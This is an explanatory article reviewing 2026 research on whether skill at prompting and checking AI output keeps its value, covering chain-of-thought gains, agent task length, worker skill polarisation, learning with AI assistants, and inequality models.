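Chain-of-thought prompting is a well-known technique that asks a model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much it still helps. The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, which they ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition maths questions, asking it to reason first raised its accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points over asking for the answer alone. But the model wrote a long reply to 79% of the questions even when told to give only the answer. To prevent this, the researchers began the answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words. Compared with those answers, reasoning first raised accuracy by 16.0 points.

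Written reasoning still helps the model a great deal, but users hardly need to ask for it. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default and that users can no longer turn this off.

Old prompting techniques can also reduce accuracy. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 smaller models five example questions, with answers but no working, before each primary-school maths question. Accuracy was 5.7 points lower on average than when they just asked for the answer. The examples nearly stopped the models from working through the problem, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. A worker using a template from an old prompting course could therefore do worse than a colleague who asks the question directly.

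Tests of older models show a similar but less uniform decline. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) had six models write 218 Python functions from five styles of prompt in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained less from elaborate prompts than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and sometimes did worse with them, but newer Qwen models still benefited substantially from examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting gave small models far smaller gains on one maths benchmark than earlier work had reported. According to *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), whether a complex, restrictive prompt helps depends on how capable the model is.

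All these tests gave the model a complete problem. People with real questions often leave out a fact that the answer depends on, as many did in ChatBench, and a model can't work out a customer's contract terms by reasoning alone. An agent with access to the company's files might find the contract, but it is less likely to find out what the boss wants from the report unless someone has written that down. Explaining the task should therefore stay useful for longer than knowing which phrases make a model perform better.

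### Longer tasks put more at stake

Checking may become less important as AI makes fewer mistakes, but people also respond to better AI by giving it longer jobs. Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It completes a five-step job without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). A newer agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, getting each step right 99.8% of the time, so its employer gives it 50-step jobs. It also completes these without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.998⁵⁰). About one job in ten still contains a mistake, but the mistake could now be in any of 50 steps, and more work depends on it.

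Whether checking matters more therefore depends on whether error rates fall faster than the jobs given to AI get longer. Longer jobs also require more of the skills specific to using agents, such as limiting permissions and reviewing plans. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill with AI helped more on questions the AI handled well, which suggests that better AI won't make the skill redundant, though their evidence comes from short quizzes.

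People take more care when more is at stake. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from April and May 2026. Prompts were vague by default, and 41% of conversations got the lowest score for breaking work into parts because the user asked for everything at once. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for the least consequential tasks and 12.4 for the most consequential, where requests were also about a fifth more specific. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the least consequential tasks, compared with 13% for the most consequential.

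The person led the work in 72% of conversations overall, but the AI did all or nearly all of the work in 59% of conversations about making presentation slides. A language model labeled the conversations. The researchers adjusted it until it agreed with them on samples of only ten conversations for each feature, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Anthropic supplied the data, which exclude its agent products.

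*KOLAB* does cover agents. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including an architect and a music producer, as they used Claude and other AI tools on problems from their own jobs that each needed at least an hour's work. The professionals acted on 692 pieces of AI output, using 65.9% as is, changing 19.1% and rejecting 15.0%.

That is far more unmodified use than in the chatbot conversations, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because one classified whole conversations, while the other followed each piece of output into programs such as design software. Using output unchanged may be sensible when it is good, and the professionals gave the final work top marks in more than half of sessions. The study doesn't show how many mistakes they let through.

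People who reported a clearer plan worked alone for longer before using the AI (correlation 0.53). Hayati and colleagues also tested whether AI could predict which output the professionals would use, change or reject. GPT-6 scored 51.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. If AI can't predict which parts of its work an expert will reject, the expert still has to find them.

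### How two similar workers can drift apart

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, by Aouad and colleagues, models how the need to check AI's work could divide a workforce. In an extension of the basic model, workers gain skill through effort, which AI partly replaces, and lose skill over time. AI can therefore raise output at every skill level and still lower average output in the long run, because workers practise less and more of them end up at the lower levels.

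The AI also sometimes fails. Before deciding how hard to work, each worker judges whether its output is good. A worker with no skill does no better than chance, and the judgement becomes more accurate as skill rises. Aouad and colleagues treat this ability to verify output as the worker's AI literacy.

In an invented example that follows these rules, a finished task is worth 1, and a worker with skill s can do a share s of it without effort. The worker can do the rest with effort, which counts as a loss of 0.5 per unit. The AI does the whole task 80% of the time and contributes nothing the other 20%. The worker's check of whether the AI succeeded is right with probability (1 + s)/2. Doing the missing work helps only if the AI has failed, so with these numbers it is worthwhile only when failure is more likely than not.

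| In 1,000 tasks | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of checks | 78% | 82% |
| Failures suspected, out of 200 | 156 | 164 |
| Good results wrongly suspected, out of 800 | 176 | 144 |
| Chance that a suspected result is a failure | 47% | 53% |
| Response to a suspected failure | Submits it anyway | Does the missing work |
| Average output | 0.912 | 0.987 |

Worker A notices most failures, but slightly more than half of A's suspicions are false alarms, so acting on them isn't worth the effort. Slightly more than half of Worker B's suspicions are correct, so B does the missing work on 308 tasks out of 1,000, while A does it on none.

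Skill can now change in steps of 0.08, between 0.40 and 0.96. Each month, every worker has a 6% chance of slipping down a step. The chance of moving up a step is 2% plus the worker's average effort per task, which makes it 2% for A, whose effort is 0, and 13% for B, whose effort is 0.11. A will probably drift towards the bottom, while B will probably climb to somewhere above 0.80, where so little work is left to do by hand that practice only just makes up for forgetting. In the long run, about 73% of a large workforce would be at the three lowest levels, 25% at the four highest, and only 2% at 0.64, where B began. Aouad and colleagues use the term "skill polarisation" for a distribution with separate peaks like this one.

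If the AI becomes reliable 95% of the time, only 19% of B's suspicions are correct, so B stops acting on them too. B's average output falls slightly, from 0.987 to 0.982, even though the AI is better. A's rises from 0.912 to 0.978. The gap in output almost disappears, and both workers' skills now decline. In this example, better AI makes the ability to check matter less from day to day, but fewer people can do the work when the AI fails.

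### Which assumptions divide the workers

The result depends on the assumption that skilled people are better at checking. Aouad and colleagues prove that skill has a single peak if everyone checks equally well. In their model, skill at the job and skill at checking always rise together. A short course that raised the accuracy of A's checks from 78% to 82% would make A's suspicions worth acting on, and A would start to practise. That is a reason to teach checking early, if a course can teach it separately from the job.

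Two other assumptions in the model are doubtful. One is that checking takes no effort, although in practice it can take longer than writing the first draft. The other is that workers learn only from their own effort, whereas the customer support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seemed to learn from the AI suggestions they read.

Workers in the basic version of the model also ignore how today's effort affects tomorrow's skill. Aouad and colleagues show that better AI can reduce output even if workers plan ahead. But they prove polarisation only for one simple relationship between input and output, and for some combinations of skill levels and rates of forgetting. In the example above, if everyone had a 7% chance of moving up without any effort, most workers would end up near the top and there would be only one peak.

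### Learning a new skill with AI

Aouad and colleagues cite an experiment that tests one part of this argument, that AI gets in the way of learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment with 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could search the web, and a random half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

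The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 SD, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 is 15% of 27. The AI group wasn't clearly faster (p = 0.39), but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check what an AI writes. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one, and had to solve them without its help.

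Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
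| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who still learned used the assistant to understand the code. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. Those who had the AI check their work did worst, which is a warning for workers who are new to a subject and leave the checking to AI.

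These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more able ones may have scored well anyway. Together, the figures imply that the group without AI averaged about 66%, so most people who used the assistant carefully learned about as much as people without it.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the developers had little reason to remember Trio afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents need less from the user, but they didn't test this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practised an elite skill in a different style from earlier ones. It doesn't establish that AI caused the change, and relies on Shen and Tamkin for causal support. In the experiment in Argentina by Cruces and colleagues, an education gap remained when people had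 to explain their work without AI.

### Why a gap can shrink and then grow

Even if workers' skills stay the same, AI's effect on inequality can reverse as the AI improves. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2026) describe a job as several tasks that each worker does with different skill. In one version there are two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the two skills. Workers hand a task to the AI if it is better at the task than they are.

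In an invented example, a job consists of drafting and judging drafts. The weaker worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and the stronger worker has a skill of 9. The AI can only draft.

| AI's skill at drafting | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |

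At first only the weaker worker uses the AI and catches up. Once the AI drafts better than both workers, both use it, and they differ only in judgement. Better drafts are worth more to the worker with better judgement, so the absolute gap between them grows again and ends up larger than before. The ratio between them, however, falls to 1.5 and stays there.

Benzell and Myers list ten studies of recent AI tools. Seven found that the tool narrowed gaps between workers, and three found that it widened them. They suggest that narrowing is common because the tools were better than the weakest workers but not better than the best. If so, repeating the experiments with today's AI could give the opposite result.

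The gap doesn't have to grow if AI improves at both tasks. If it also reaches 36 at judging, both workers produce 36 and the gap is zero. Benzell and Myers conclude that balanced progress is the quickest way to equality. Whether AI literacy keeps its value may therefore depend on how quickly AI learns to judge work relative to producing it.

Benzell and Myers also measured whether people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at another, and found a correlation of 0.61 between maths and verbal test scores among 1,618 American workers. But a firm tends to hire people of similar overall ability, so its workers who are worse at one task may be better at the other, and AI drafts could change which of them perform best.

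The model also assumes that workers always know whether the AI is better than they are. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this conflicts with some experiments, in which people did worse with AI than without it. Knowing when to rely on AI is part of AI literacy, so the model leaves out one way the skill could matter.

### What evidence would favour each side

Researchers could learn a lot by giving the same people an older and a newer AI, along with short and long tasks from their own jobs:

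| Measurement | Skill matters less if | Skill matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work from vague and careful instructions | The difference shrinks with newer AI | The difference persists, especially on long tasks |
| AI alone compared with AI and a skilled person | The skilled person adds less each time | The skilled person still adds as much or more |
| Mistakes left in finished work | They become rare and cheap, even when nobody checks | They become costlier, and skilled checkers catch many more |
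| Differences among users of the same AI | They narrow by both subtraction and division | They widen by both |

The tests of prompting techniques cover part of the first row, short questions with all the facts supplied, and they support the view that skill matters less. Epoch AI found that no model met its standard for staff work, so a skilled person may still be able to add something, but the finding doesn't show which people can.

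Testing for polarisation would take longer. Researchers could randomly give some new employees an AI, then test how well everyone works without it every few months for a year or two. Gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so researchers would need to see whether fewer people with AI scored in the middle over time, and whether those who started out slightly better at checking pulled ahead. If a randomly chosen group of the employees with AI were also taught to check its work in the first month, and fewer of them fell behind, that would be strong evidence for teaching the skill early.
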